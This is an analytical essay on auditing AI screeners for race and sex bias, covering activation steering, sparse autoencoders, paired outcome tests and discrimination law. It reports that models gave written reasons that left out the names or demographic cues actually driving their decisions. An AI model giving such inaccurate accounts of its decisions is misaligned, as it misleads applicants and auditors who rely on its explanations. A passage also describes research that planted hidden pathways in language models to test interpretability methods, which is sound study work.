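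The example is contrived and doesn't show that Gemma works like this, but interpretability researchers have worried about the same possibility in real networks. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common ways of editing activations, including patching with a difference in means, produce activations unlike any the model computes by itself. This is often harmless because later layers ignore the unusual part. In what they call pernicious cases, the edit activates a hidden pathway that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour, and the output may still be exactly what the researcher expected. Whether this is a problem depends on the claim being tested. A large edit can fairly test what an attacker with access to the weights could achieve and still be a poor test of why the model turned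 someone down.

Liu and Chen (2026) went further in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planting hidden pathways in four language models, much like the extra part planted in the screener. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the researchers knew which edits depended on them. In one task, which concerned gender, the model had to continue a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

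One safeguard is to check how far an edited activation lies from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that edited activations in another Gemma 3 model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and lengths within about 10% of them, both inside the natural range. A push at right angles to an activation, with 40% of its length, would lower the cosine to about 0.93. By that standard, the strongest pushes in the mortgage study were well outside the natural range, although multiples of 5 or 10 might have passed.

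However, passing such a check is not enough. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen found that an edit's distance from the nearest natural activation identified misleading successes with an AUC of only 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing, because edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to look more natural than the others. A better test was to rerun the model while keeping each neuron in the later layers within the range it shows on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, and measure how much of the decision survived. This test detected misleading successes with an AUC of 0.82 or more when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It did much worse on the larger models when the pathway produced only an unusual combination of normal values.

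It is less clear how often this happens in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their normal range, which is reassuring for anyone who uses steering. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one grammar task, but only when the researchers searched for an effective direction after ruling out the obvious ones. Tripathy and Buckmann used a plain difference in averages, which by design is less likely to find such a pathway. But Liu and Chen multiplied their differences in averages by 5 at most, so their low rates for unmodified models may not extend to a multiple of 40.

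### When the feature that moves a model isn't the one it relies on

The mortgage study does not show what a steering effect would look like in a model that does treat people differently by race. *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) is a useful comparison because it tests both strong steering on race and the removal of race in a model with measurable racial gaps.

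Researchers ran hospital discharge summaries through two Gemma 2 models and used sparse autoencoders to find the feature that best predicted that a patient was Black. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The feature was active on phrases such as "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. The researchers then strengthened this feature while the models read 500 patient histories, and asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively, although the models then usually described the patient as white. None of the models' written explanations gave race as a reason.

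The comparison between Black and white features makes this stronger evidence of a racial association than the mortgage placebo. The size of the effect is less informative, because Ahsan and Wallace chose how strongly to steer the model partly by looking for a high share of "yes" answers, while penalising strengths that garbled the text. Their figures are therefore close to the largest effect steering could produce, and they don't estimate how often a real patient's race leads to a worse prediction.

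The researchers inserted either "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical patient records and asked the models more realistic questions, such as whether the notes contained signs of a particular condition or whether a patient should get pain medication. All five combinations of model and task showed a statistically significant racial gap in the scores for "yes" and "no", though not always in the same direction. The largest gap was 0.51, for uterine fibroids. If a model had a 50% chance of answering "yes" for a patient described as white, a gap of that size would raise the chance to about 62% for the same patient described as Black.

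So race did affect the output. But when the researchers switched off every feature they had identified as racial, seven in one model and nine in the other, the gap stayed the same in three of the five cases and fell by only 0.05 in the fibroids task. The feature that had dramatic effects when strengthened was apparently not the main way race influenced these answers. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in complicated tasks the models spread race across many features and mix it with medical concepts. In a simple task, where a model had to invent a patient who abused cocaine, removing one feature cut the share of Black patients from 88% to 46%, so how much a feature matters can depend heavily on the task.

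An auditor can therefore wrongly infer a gap or miss a real one. Steering can have a large effect where ordinary decisions show no gap, as in Gemma's mortgage decisions, and removing the known race features can have almost no effect where there is a gap. In a version of the second problem, Tripathy and Buckmann's sparse autoencoders found no recognisable race feature in Gemma, even though the group averages clearly differed.

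In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) reached a similar conclusion about individual neurons. They trained probes on three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) to recognise race and ethnicity in toxic statements and clinical notes. They then looked for neurons in the last four layers whose output pointed in the same direction as the probe. Some of these neurons corresponded to group labels such as "Asian", and others to countries, languages or surnames.

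In the main experiment, the models read clinical notes with only indirect clues to a patient's race, such as language or country, and had to choose the race. Llama wrongly labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. High activity was a poor guide to which neurons influenced these errors. The neurons linked to indirect clues about Asian patients were consistently active, but suppressing them corrected fewer answers than suppressing the neurons linked to explicit labels, even though those neurons had an average activation below zero.

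Hu and colleagues also show why the size of an edit matters. They forced the chosen neurons to strongly negative values, using multiples of 5, 10 and 20. At 5, Qwen gave the right answer for every patient on whom it had previously made its most common error, although there were only 27 of them. At 20, it answered "unknown" 63% of the time, so an auditor who tried only that multiple would have learned mostly how to break the model.

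The experiment provides limited evidence about discrimination because the researchers asked the models to name a race. A neuron that helps to produce the word "Asian" would be expected to affect that answer. The researchers didn't test whether the same neurons change a diagnosis or a treatment, and the experiment doesn't show that they would change a hiring decision.

The closest parallel to the résumé screener is *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, by Keren Fuentes and Aaron Mueller. They gave three models 111 résumés for an IT job under names that suggested different races and genders. Hiring rates didn't differ significantly between groups, but the models' internal scores for expertise did. Steering Gemma-2-2B towards greater expertise raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering it towards less expertise lowered the rate to 24.8%.

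Names affect expertise and expertise affects hiring, but the two effects were not measured on a common scale, so they can't be combined to predict how much names should affect hiring. If changing a name moved the expertise score one-fiftieth as far as steering did, and hiring responded in proportion, the hiring rate would change by half a percentage point. A change that small could not be detected with 111 résumés and might not matter much anyway. If the name moved the score a quarter as far, the lack of a gap in hiring would need an explanation.

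Results from one of the three models, Llama-3-8B, also cast doubt on the chain. When Fuentes and Mueller raised the expertise score, the model hired slightly more people, and when they lowered it, the model hired far fewer. Among the unedited résumés, however, the candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than the ones it accepted. At least in this model, raising the score is therefore not equivalent to finding a résumé whose score is already high.

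### Less encoding, more bias

A model that encodes less about race can be more biased, which suggests that encoding race is not dangerous in itself. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found this by comparing the basic version of Llama 3 with one that its developer, Meta, had aligned, meaning trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

The researchers asked two kinds of question, adapted from psychological tests of human stereotypes. In the explicit questions, they asked the model whether it agreed that, for example, "black" goes with a revolver. In the implicit ones, they asked it to match the words "black" and "white" with a revolver and a wallet. Alignment reduced the share of biased answers to explicit questions from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the implicit questions, where an unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative word half the time, the share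 of biased answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

To find out why, Sun and colleagues used a smaller version of Llama 3 and copied the activations for "black" and "white" from these matching tasks into a new prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The answers leaned very slightly towards race with activations from the basic model, but towards colour with activations from the aligned model. They think that alignment had taught the model to be careful about race, but that this safeguard didn't operate when the model failed to represent the words as racial.

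They tested this by replacing the activations for the two words with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white". The smaller model's rate of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The objection about extreme pushes applies less here because the replacement activations came from real text, although copying activations between prompts can still create unnatural combinations. Further training that taught the model to treat the words as racial reduced the rate to 42.4%.

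The result is easy to overstate because the researchers counted any pairing of "black" with a negative word as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial, but a model that takes "black" as a colour may be repeating associations with darkness. When they used names instead of colours, the aligned model made the biased pairing only 38.5% of the time. Names are also what a screener would see on a résumé. Still, the study is a warning against grading models by how little they encode about race, because a model may need to represent race to avoid a stereotype.

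Two other studies suggest that encoding is an even weaker guide to behaviour. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found that when a worker's gender was unclear, several models that describe pictures internally associated florists, nurses and preschool teachers with women, but called the worker male when they had to choose. An auditor who predicted the output from the encoding would have predicted the wrong gender. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), the model OLMo-2 never guessed that the writer of a prompt in African American English was Black, yet it showed larger differences in its responses to that dialect than any other model tested. Its activations may still have contained information about race, because the study asked the model to guess rather than probing them.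 But the model could equally have reacted to the style of writing without representing race at all.

### Separating a risk from an unused signal

Two compatible claims are at issue. The first is that a model encodes race but doesn't use it in its current decisions. Gemma's equal approval rates support this for mortgage applications that differ only by name. The equal hiring rates in Fuentes and Mueller's tests also support it, but less firmly because the tests used so few résumés. The second claim is that the encoding is a risk because a change in the model or its surroundings could bring it into use. The steering results of Tripathy and Buckmann and of Ahsan and Wallace support this, but they don't show how likely such a change is.

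The risk is most concrete when a system uses a model's activations instead of its final answer. For example, a vendor might rank résumés by comparing the activations they produce with those for successful employees. Alignment mostly shapes what a model writes, so it might offer little protection in this case. A difference in activations that had no effect on a "yes" or "no" answer could directly affect the ranking.

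For an ordinary screener, an auditor could test the first claim with a graded version of the mortgage experiment. The auditor would start with a push equal to the average difference between groups and increase it in small steps. Each step would include placebo vectors of the same length. The auditor should also report how much real applicants vary along the race direction, to show which pushes are realistic. Suppose decisions start to change at three times the average difference. A first name alone might not move an applicant that far, but a name, a college and a neighbourhood together might. A paired test that varied all three could check this. If nothing happens below thirty times the difference, it is hard to think of a résumé that would trigger the effect.

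Affine editing would be a second check. If removing the difference between the groups along a direction changes neither the decisions nor the model's confidence, the model probably isn't using that direction. But two pathways that cancel each other out would give the same result. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that Gemma suppresses a racial signal, which implies something similar. Testing this would require blocking the suspected pathways one at a time.

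Researchers could test whether models that are easier to steer are more likely to become biased later. They could take thirty open models that all pass the same paired test and measure how much each model's internal representation of race or sex must be altered to change a tenth of its decisions. They could then make changes that vendors routinely make, such as rewriting the instructions, installing an update or training the model further on ordinary sales or lending records, and repeat the paired test. A steering test would give an employer useful warning only if the models that were easiest to steer became biased more often.

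Tripathy and Buckmann propose research along these lines, and showed that an automated search for new instructions, or a very small amount of further training, could make Gemma approve fewer Black-named applicants. But both methods were aimed at producing bias. A fair control would use them to bias the model against an arbitrary group, such as applicants from one county. If that proved just as easy, the experiments would show that Gemma is easy to bias, but nothing specific about how it represents race.

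## Whether internal tests find disparities that outcome tests miss

Gemma's activations contained a racial signal that didn't show up in its mortgage decisions. An internal test would be more useful to an auditor if it exposed a real gap in decisions that outcome tests had missed. Karvonen and Marks's study comes closest to showing this. They found large gaps in models that had looked fair, then closed them by editing activations. But they found the gaps with a more realistic paired test, and used the activations mainly to explain and remove them.

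### Gaps that appear under realistic conditions

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from the information technology sector and gave each one names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman. Four open models and three commercial ones (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) decided whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In this simple test, the average racial gap in interview rates was at most about 2 percentage points in every model.

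The researchers then added details that a real employer might include. When the prompt described Meta's locations and culture with text from its careers page, the three commercial models favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, average gaps reached 12 points. Every substantial gap favoured Black over White applicants or women over men. Deleting the phrases praising diversity from Meta's text left the gaps about as large, and a prompt for a Palantir job in Texas produced gaps in the same direction.

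The wording of the anti-bias instruction also mattered. Mistral Small 24B, one of the open models, gave these results with Meta's description:

| Instruction | White applicants accepted | Black applicants accepted | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short legal reminder | 29.7% | 44.1% | 14.4 | 0.67 |
| Warning about legal consequences | 30.2% | 34.2% | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| Check for hidden assumptions | 36.0% | 50.9% | 14.9 | 0.71 |
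| Long statement on fair hiring | 39.8% | 52.8% | 13.0 | 0.75 |

If these were real selection rates, the model would pass the four-fifths rule under one instruction and fail it under the other three. An employer that tested the model with one instruction and deployed it with another could therefore be wrong about whether the deployed model passes.

A gap in percentage points can also look small when an employer is very selective. In one test, GPT-4o had to write out its reasoning and accept only exceptional candidates. Under one of the instructions, it accepted 12.6% of the women and 6.3% of the men. The gap is only 6.3 points, but men were accepted at half the rate of women, a ratio of 0.50.

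Selectivity may explain part of the difference between the simple and realistic tests. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants in the simple test and 40% with Meta's description. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few applicants are close enough to the borderline for a name to change the answer. If a Black-sounding name added 0.49 to the score that σ converts into a probability, the gap would be nearly 12 points at an acceptance rate of 40%, about the average in the table, but less than 6 points at 87%. Mistral's gap in the simple test was only 2 points, so Meta's description probably changed how the model treated names as well as how many people it accepted. An auditor who could see the probabilities behind the answers might be able to separate the two effects.

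The researchers also removed the names and added a line saying the applicant belonged to a particular college's alumni network. They compared two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, with Georgetown and Emory. The open models favoured the historically Black colleges by an average of up to 7.6 points. A paired test that swapped only names would have missed this disparity, and deleting names would not have prevented it.

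These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the prompts said almost nothing about the job. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota et al., 2026) reports a newer test, in which five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. The versions with female names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore gender barely reduced the difference, but removing the names eliminated nearly all of it. The experiment therefore identified the name as the main cause without examining any model's internals.

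Outcome tests can also disagree with each other because they measure different things. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for benefits such as a promotion or a mortgage. He swapped the sex labels so that each document was presented as the man's and as the woman's. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. An earlier study he cites found a similar preference when models compared résumés head to head, but results closer to parity when they rated résumés one at a time.

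*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) studied older models and found that they were more likely to hire women but that most recommended paying them less. An auditor who tested only hiring or only pay would have found a bias in one direction and missed the other. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten output tests on ten frontier models and found that the tests ranked the models differently. So if one outcome test misses a disparity, another might still detect it.

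### Written reasons that leave out race and sex

Auditors may not be able to detect discrimination by reading the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Karvonen and Marks examined this reasoning from three commercial models in tests where the decisions showed a significant gap. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any reasoning that mentioned race or gender.

They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason before answering, in a setting where it accepted Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the demographic cues changed its answer on 63 résumés, and its reasoning didn't acknowledge those cues in any of them.

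In one example, Claude accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker based on the same résumé. Its explanation for accepting Williams cited skills from government and military work as transferable to a technology company. Its explanation for rejecting Baker listed the same background as a weakness, along with a résumé that looked outdated and a missing location. A recruiter who read only one of these explanations would have had little reason to doubt it.

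The reasoning still affected the decisions. Asking the commercial models to write out their reasoning largely removed the racial gap with Meta's description, but the gap returned when the prompt also demanded high selectivity. The reasoning may not have been deliberately misleading, because the model may be unable to identify what changed its answer. This problem also occurs outside discrimination. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X sometimes gave plausible arguments for answering "yes" to both.

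### What editing the activations added

Karvonen and Marks used artificial decision scenarios to find directions for race and sex in the four open models. They then applied affine editing, which moves activations to the midpoint between groups, while the models screened real résumés. The average gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1 point. They couldn't try this on the commercial models because they had no access to the weights.

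The edit gave the researchers a remedy and some evidence of cause, which was clearest in the college test. Colleges differ in prestige and other ways, so the paired test alone couldn't show that the models were responding to race. The racial direction came from unrelated scenarios, yet removing it changed Gemma-3 12B's average gap from 7.6 points in favour of the historically Black colleges to about 2 points in favour of the others. If the model had been responding only to prestige, the edit should have changed the gap much less.

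But the edit changed more than the gap. The table shows average acceptance rates with Meta's description and each model's loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | White / Black before | White / Black after | Loss on MMLU in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 34% / 46% | 33% / 33% | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79% / 81% | 80% / 79% | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81% / 85% | 86% / 87% | 1.11 |
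| Gemma-3 12B | 48% / 59% | 67% / 67% | 3.71 |

The researchers attribute the changes in overall acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but that doesn't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Closing its gap could have brought both groups to any rate between 48% and 59%, but the edit raised both to 67%. The directions may carry other information that matters to the decision, or the edit may have raised acceptance rates for an unrelated reason. An edit of the same size along a direction from scrambled labels would help distinguish these explanations. In the simple test, where the models had shown little bias, the edit changed acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points.

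The 2.5-point limit also applies only to averages over the four instructions. Under one instruction, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 3.6 points before the edit and 5.4 points after it. The increase is only four decisions in a group of 222, so it may be noise, but an employer would use one instruction, not an average of four.

Karvonen and Marks tested whether an internal test could find something new by predicting the gaps before the realistic test revealed them. While the models still looked fair, the researchers traced which sparse autoencoder features most influenced the choice between "yes" and "no". Models with more race- or gender-related features near the top of the list seemed to show larger gaps later. But the sample of models was small, and the researchers had made so many choices in the analysis that they worried the pattern was due to chance. Their attempts to predict which anti-bias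 instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

### A hiring tool that passed overall and failed for particular jobs

An outcome audit can also miss a disparity by combining jobs that it should examine separately. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, the company whose code academics audited in 2020. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database, then used the model to decide whether to recommend each applicant.

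Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The company's researchers had earlier pooled results the same way and found no difference that would prompt scrutiny.

Bommasani and colleagues instead tested each position that had enough applicants of known race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. By this standard, 10.6% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for each of these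 positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

The results varied by type of job. In computing and mathematics, 16.7% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 3.1% in sales. Sarah Bana illustrates how an average can hide this variation with a hypothetical model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs (quoted in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

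Averaging often seems to hide the harm even without an opposite bias elsewhere, because the study found adverse impact on White applicants in only 0.5% of positions. Suppose an algorithm screens the same number of Black and White applicants for each of ten positions. It recommends 58% of the White applicants for every position, but 55% of the Black applicants for nine positions and 40% for the tenth. The ratio for the tenth position is 40/58, or 0.69, but the overall ratio is 53.5/58, or 0.92. Bommasani and colleagues note that the official example for New York's Local Law 144 also appears to merge data from different positions and employers.

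The researchers found these disparities without looking inside the models. The 2020 audit had examined how pymetrics built its models, and found that the seven it inspected were constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. Both results can be true because the company used hundreds of models, and one that meets the four-fifths rule on its training data can fail it on later applicants. Looking inside the models for a direction that represents race might not have helped either. If groups differ in how they play a game and the model scores that difference, the model can produce a racial gap without representing race.

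About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, which the researchers think led them to underestimate adverse impact. They also couldn't determine whether the scores predicted job performance or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. The results therefore don't prove that any employer broke the law.

Because the data included each person's applications to different employers, the study also found a pattern that no test of a single model could reveal. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than expected if the decisions were independent. In data from a large experiment with made-up applications to 108 American companies, most of which probably didn't share a screening vendor, such repeated rejections were no more common than expected by chance.

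### Whether bias in representations predicts bias in decisions

If internal bias reliably predicted biased decisions, an auditor could use it as an early warning even without knowing the mechanism. Researchers first tested this on word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. A standard measure called WEAT checks, for example, whether male words are closer than female words to career words. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, made embeddings more or less biased and used them to train hundreds of models, some to identify whom a pronoun refers to and others to detect hate speech. The correlation between WEAT and bias in these tasks was moderately high in a few conditions, but zero or negative in most.

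Part of the problem was that the two measures often concerned different biases. When *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) calculated the internal measure with words from the application tests, the correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed near zero for hate speech. A correlation can also depend on using the same dataset for both measures. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with bias in an application when both used the same dataset. When the internal measure used a different dataset, r² fell to 0.025, so it explained only 2.5% of the variation in the application's bias. The result with different datasets is more relevant to an auditor, who needs predictions that hold for new résumés.

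Some newer results look much stronger. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave four language models sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers, such as a nurse and a farmer. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose that worker when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They did this first with the model continuing the text, then with a prompt that set out the task. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

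However, both scores come from the model's outputs, so this experiment compares one outcome test with another. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the bias stays the same size. If the scores for three occupations changed from 40, 20 and −20 to 20, 10 and −10, the correlation would be 1 although every bias had halved. Similarly, the average bias in Llama 3 70B fell from 22% to 10% with a prompt.

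*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found almost no connection between stereotypes and decisions in eight recent models. The models guessed the social status of people with different Chilean surnames by dividing 100 points among possible schools or universities. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the high-status options 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. The models then scored identical candidates under both kinds of surname for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. In five of the eight models, including Gemini, the results were precise enough to rule out an average difference in scores larger than a tenth of a standard deviation.

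The correlation between association and decisions across the eight models was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so based on this figure alone, the relationship could be strong or absent. Gemini's results are more informative because they show that a model can associate a name with high status and still make a decision that doesn't reflect that association. But this study measured associations by asking questions rather than reading activations.

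BiasLens, which Gao and colleagues built from sparse autoencoder features, measures bias in activations. On two Gemma 2 models, its scores correlated positively with every behavioural measure they tried, but those measures didn't involve screening applicants. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) similarly points out that earlier research on language models mostly studied generated text rather than structured decisions. There is still little evidence on whether a bias score from activations can predict which screening models will treat real applicants differently.

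### The missing blind comparison

Outcome tests found every gap in decisions described above, including those caused by adding company descriptions and those not visible in pooled data. Internal tests provided evidence that race was involved in the college result, a way to reduce the gaps, and a warning about a racial signal that Gemma didn't appear to use. None of these studies used an internal test to find a gap in deployment and then confirmed it in real decisions.

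A fair comparison would have two teams audit the same deployed screener without seeing each other's results. One team could submit any résumé and see the screener's answers and probabilities. The other could also inspect and edit its activations. Both would have the same amount of time and computing power. Before seeing any real decisions, each team would record which jobs and cues it expected to produce a gap, along with the gap's direction and rough size. A third team would then check these predictions against the selection rates of later applicants and a large new paired test.

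The teams could also audit 50 copies of the screener, 25 of them with a hidden penalty for, say, membership of a women's club. Suppose the outcome team found 18 of the 25 faults and the internal team found 16. The internal test would still be worth adding if 5 of its 16 were faults the outcome team had missed, because together they would have found 23. But if each team also flagged 2 of the 25 clean copies, and those were different copies, using both tests would raise the number of false alarms from 2 to 4.

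## Whether a finding inside a model amounts to unlawful discrimination

Even finding every hidden penalty in those 50 screeners would not show that anyone broke the law. Discrimination statutes restrict how employers, lenders and sometimes vendors treat people. A bias signal is evidence about a model, and a claimant must take several more steps to build a case against a company from it.

### From a bias signal to liability

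| Step | Evidence it needs | What internal analysis can add |
|---|---|---|
| The model encodes the attribute | A probe that works on new résumés | Most of the evidence |
| The attribute changes decisions | Paired tests, or edits to activations checked against placebos | Evidence of cause, including for cues nobody thought to vary |
| The deployed practice produces a disparity or an adverse decision | Selection rates, cut-offs, version logs, records of what recruiters did | Very little |
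| A real person suffers harm and can sue | An application, a rejection and a defendant the statute covers | A rerun of that person's own application |
| The practice is not justified | Validation studies and comparisons with alternatives | Possibly a less discriminatory alternative |

Few legal claims require all of this. None of the laws discussed so far forbids a model from encoding sex. A disparate-impact claimant can start with selection rates without mentioning encoding. A disparate-treatment claimant doesn't have to show a gap between groups, but she must show that the attribute affected a decision about her and, in the United States, usually that someone intended it to.

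A model's effect on applicants depends on the employer's cut-off and on what recruiters do with the results. Suppose a screener scores résumés out of 100 and deducts two points from every woman's score, and applicants who score at least 70 get a phone call. The penalty changes the result only for women who would otherwise have scored at least 70 but less than 72. If 40 of 1,000 women fall in that range, 40 miss the call. If the employer lowers the cut-off to 50, and only five women would otherwise have scored at least 50 but less than 52, five miss it. If the cut-off stays at 70 but recruiters reread the rejected résumés and reinstate half of the 40 women, 20 miss it. The model's activations are the same in every case, so an auditor who studied only the model could not tell how many women missed a call because of the penalty.

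Proving harm to one person can be hard. If the screener always gives the same résumé the same answer, an expert can rerun Emily's under a man's name and see whether she would have received a callback. If the model answers partly at random, her résumé might get a "yes" 40% of the time under her own name and 60% of the time under Greg's. In 100 runs under each name, the screener would on average reject it 60 times as Emily's and 40 times as Greg's. If switching to Greg's name never turns a "yes" into a "no", sex explains 20 of the 60 rejections under Emily's name, or one in three.

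A civil claimant normally has to prove that a fact is more likely than not to be true. A court that required but-for cause could therefore rule against Emily, even though the screener plainly penalises women. She would have a stronger case under Title VII's motivating-factor rule. Three hundred rejected women in her position could also show that about 100 of them lost a call because of their sex, though nobody could identify which 100.

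Federal courts also require a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them sue over the inaccuracy because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. It ruled that the other 6,332, whose alerts had stayed in the company's files, could not. A racial signal in a model's activations that never affects an answer looks similar to the alerts TransUnion never sent out.

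The injury does not have to be large. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Court held that an employee challenging a job transfer under Title VII must show only "some harm". Losing an interview should easily meet that standard.

### Two findings taken through the steps

The mortgage experiment with Gemma shows that the model encoded applicants' race, but the model approved White-named and Black-named applicants at almost the same rate. A Black applicant who cited the activations as evidence of discrimination would therefore have no worse treatment to complain of.

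Equal totals don't quite settle the question, because disparate treatment concerns individuals. In 12 of the 1,500 pairs, Gemma approved only the White-named applicant. If 12 real Black applicants had submitted those files, the lender couldn't defend itself by pointing to the 10 pairs in which Gemma approved only the Black-named applicant. But before attributing the 12 denials to race, an auditor would have to swap one White name for another. If that changed about as many answers, Gemma was probably reacting to names haphazardly, and the law offers no remedy for having one White name rather than another. In any case, the applicants were fictional, so nobody had an injury to sue over.

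The case for unlawful discrimination is stronger for the hiring models with a 12-point gap, because the paired test shows that demographic cues changed their decisions. If an employer had used Mistral on real applicants and accepted 34% of White and 46% of Black applicants, as the model did on average with Meta's description, the ratio of the two rates would have been 0.74, below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule. Rejected White applicants whose résumés were accepted under a Black-sounding name would have unusually direct evidence of discrimination.

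But the researchers ran a simulation with a prompt they wrote themselves, and no applicant was awaiting a callback, so the finding doesn't cover any deployed practice. The evidence for a legal case would come from outside the model. A claimant would need the employer's actual instructions, cut-off and model version, plus records of what recruiters did with the answers. The employer might then validate the screener against later job performance, and the claimant might propose a version that doesn't see names.

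A real employer that deployed such a model might not know that names affected its output. The employer's prompt might even tell the model not to discriminate, as the researchers' prompts did. The most disputed legal question here is whether that employer has committed disparate treatment.

### Whether a model's use of race is disparate treatment

Whether discrimination is classed as intentional or as disparate impact affects what a claimant can win. Under Title VII, a court can award back pay for disparate impact, but compensatory and punitive damages are available only for intentional discrimination. An employer also can't defend intentional discrimination as a business necessity.

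The argument that such a finding amounts to disparate treatment starts from the statute's words "because of". The but-for test in *Bostock* doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, and a paired test can supply the evidence for it. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect any children they might have. The Supreme Court held that the absence of a malevolent motive did not make an explicitly discriminatory policy neutral.

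If an employer's code took two points off every woman's score, few people would doubt that the employer had a policy of marking women down. A model that infers an applicant's sex and lowers her score because she is a woman does the same thing through its weights. Showing that a model does this is probably the strongest legal use of internal evidence. An outcome gap alone is consistent with a neutral practice that has an uneven effect. If removing the direction that represents sex in the model restores the women's scores, that suggests the practice was never neutral.

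British law may reach this result more easily. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that lawyers have been too quick to classify algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. Under *James v Eastleigh*, a criterion can be directly discriminatory in itself, whatever the motive of the person applying it. A court following that approach could examine the criterion a model had learned without looking for intent behind it.

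Amazon's model, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's", is a plausible candidate for direct discrimination. The fact that most women's résumés don't contain the word may not matter. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire someone because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since an employer can refuse only women for that reason. Most women who apply for jobs aren't pregnant either. If the same reasoning covered Amazon's model, the employer could not try to justify the penalty, as it could if the discrimination were indirect.

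The case against treating such a finding as unlawful discrimination rests on the American requirement of intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), Massachusetts gave veterans an absolute preference for civil service jobs, knowing that nearly all veterans were men. The Supreme Court upheld the preference because the legislature had adopted it in spite of its effect on women, not because of it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts use similar language under Title VII. A model has no intent, and an employer that hasn't tested it may not even know how it affects different groups.

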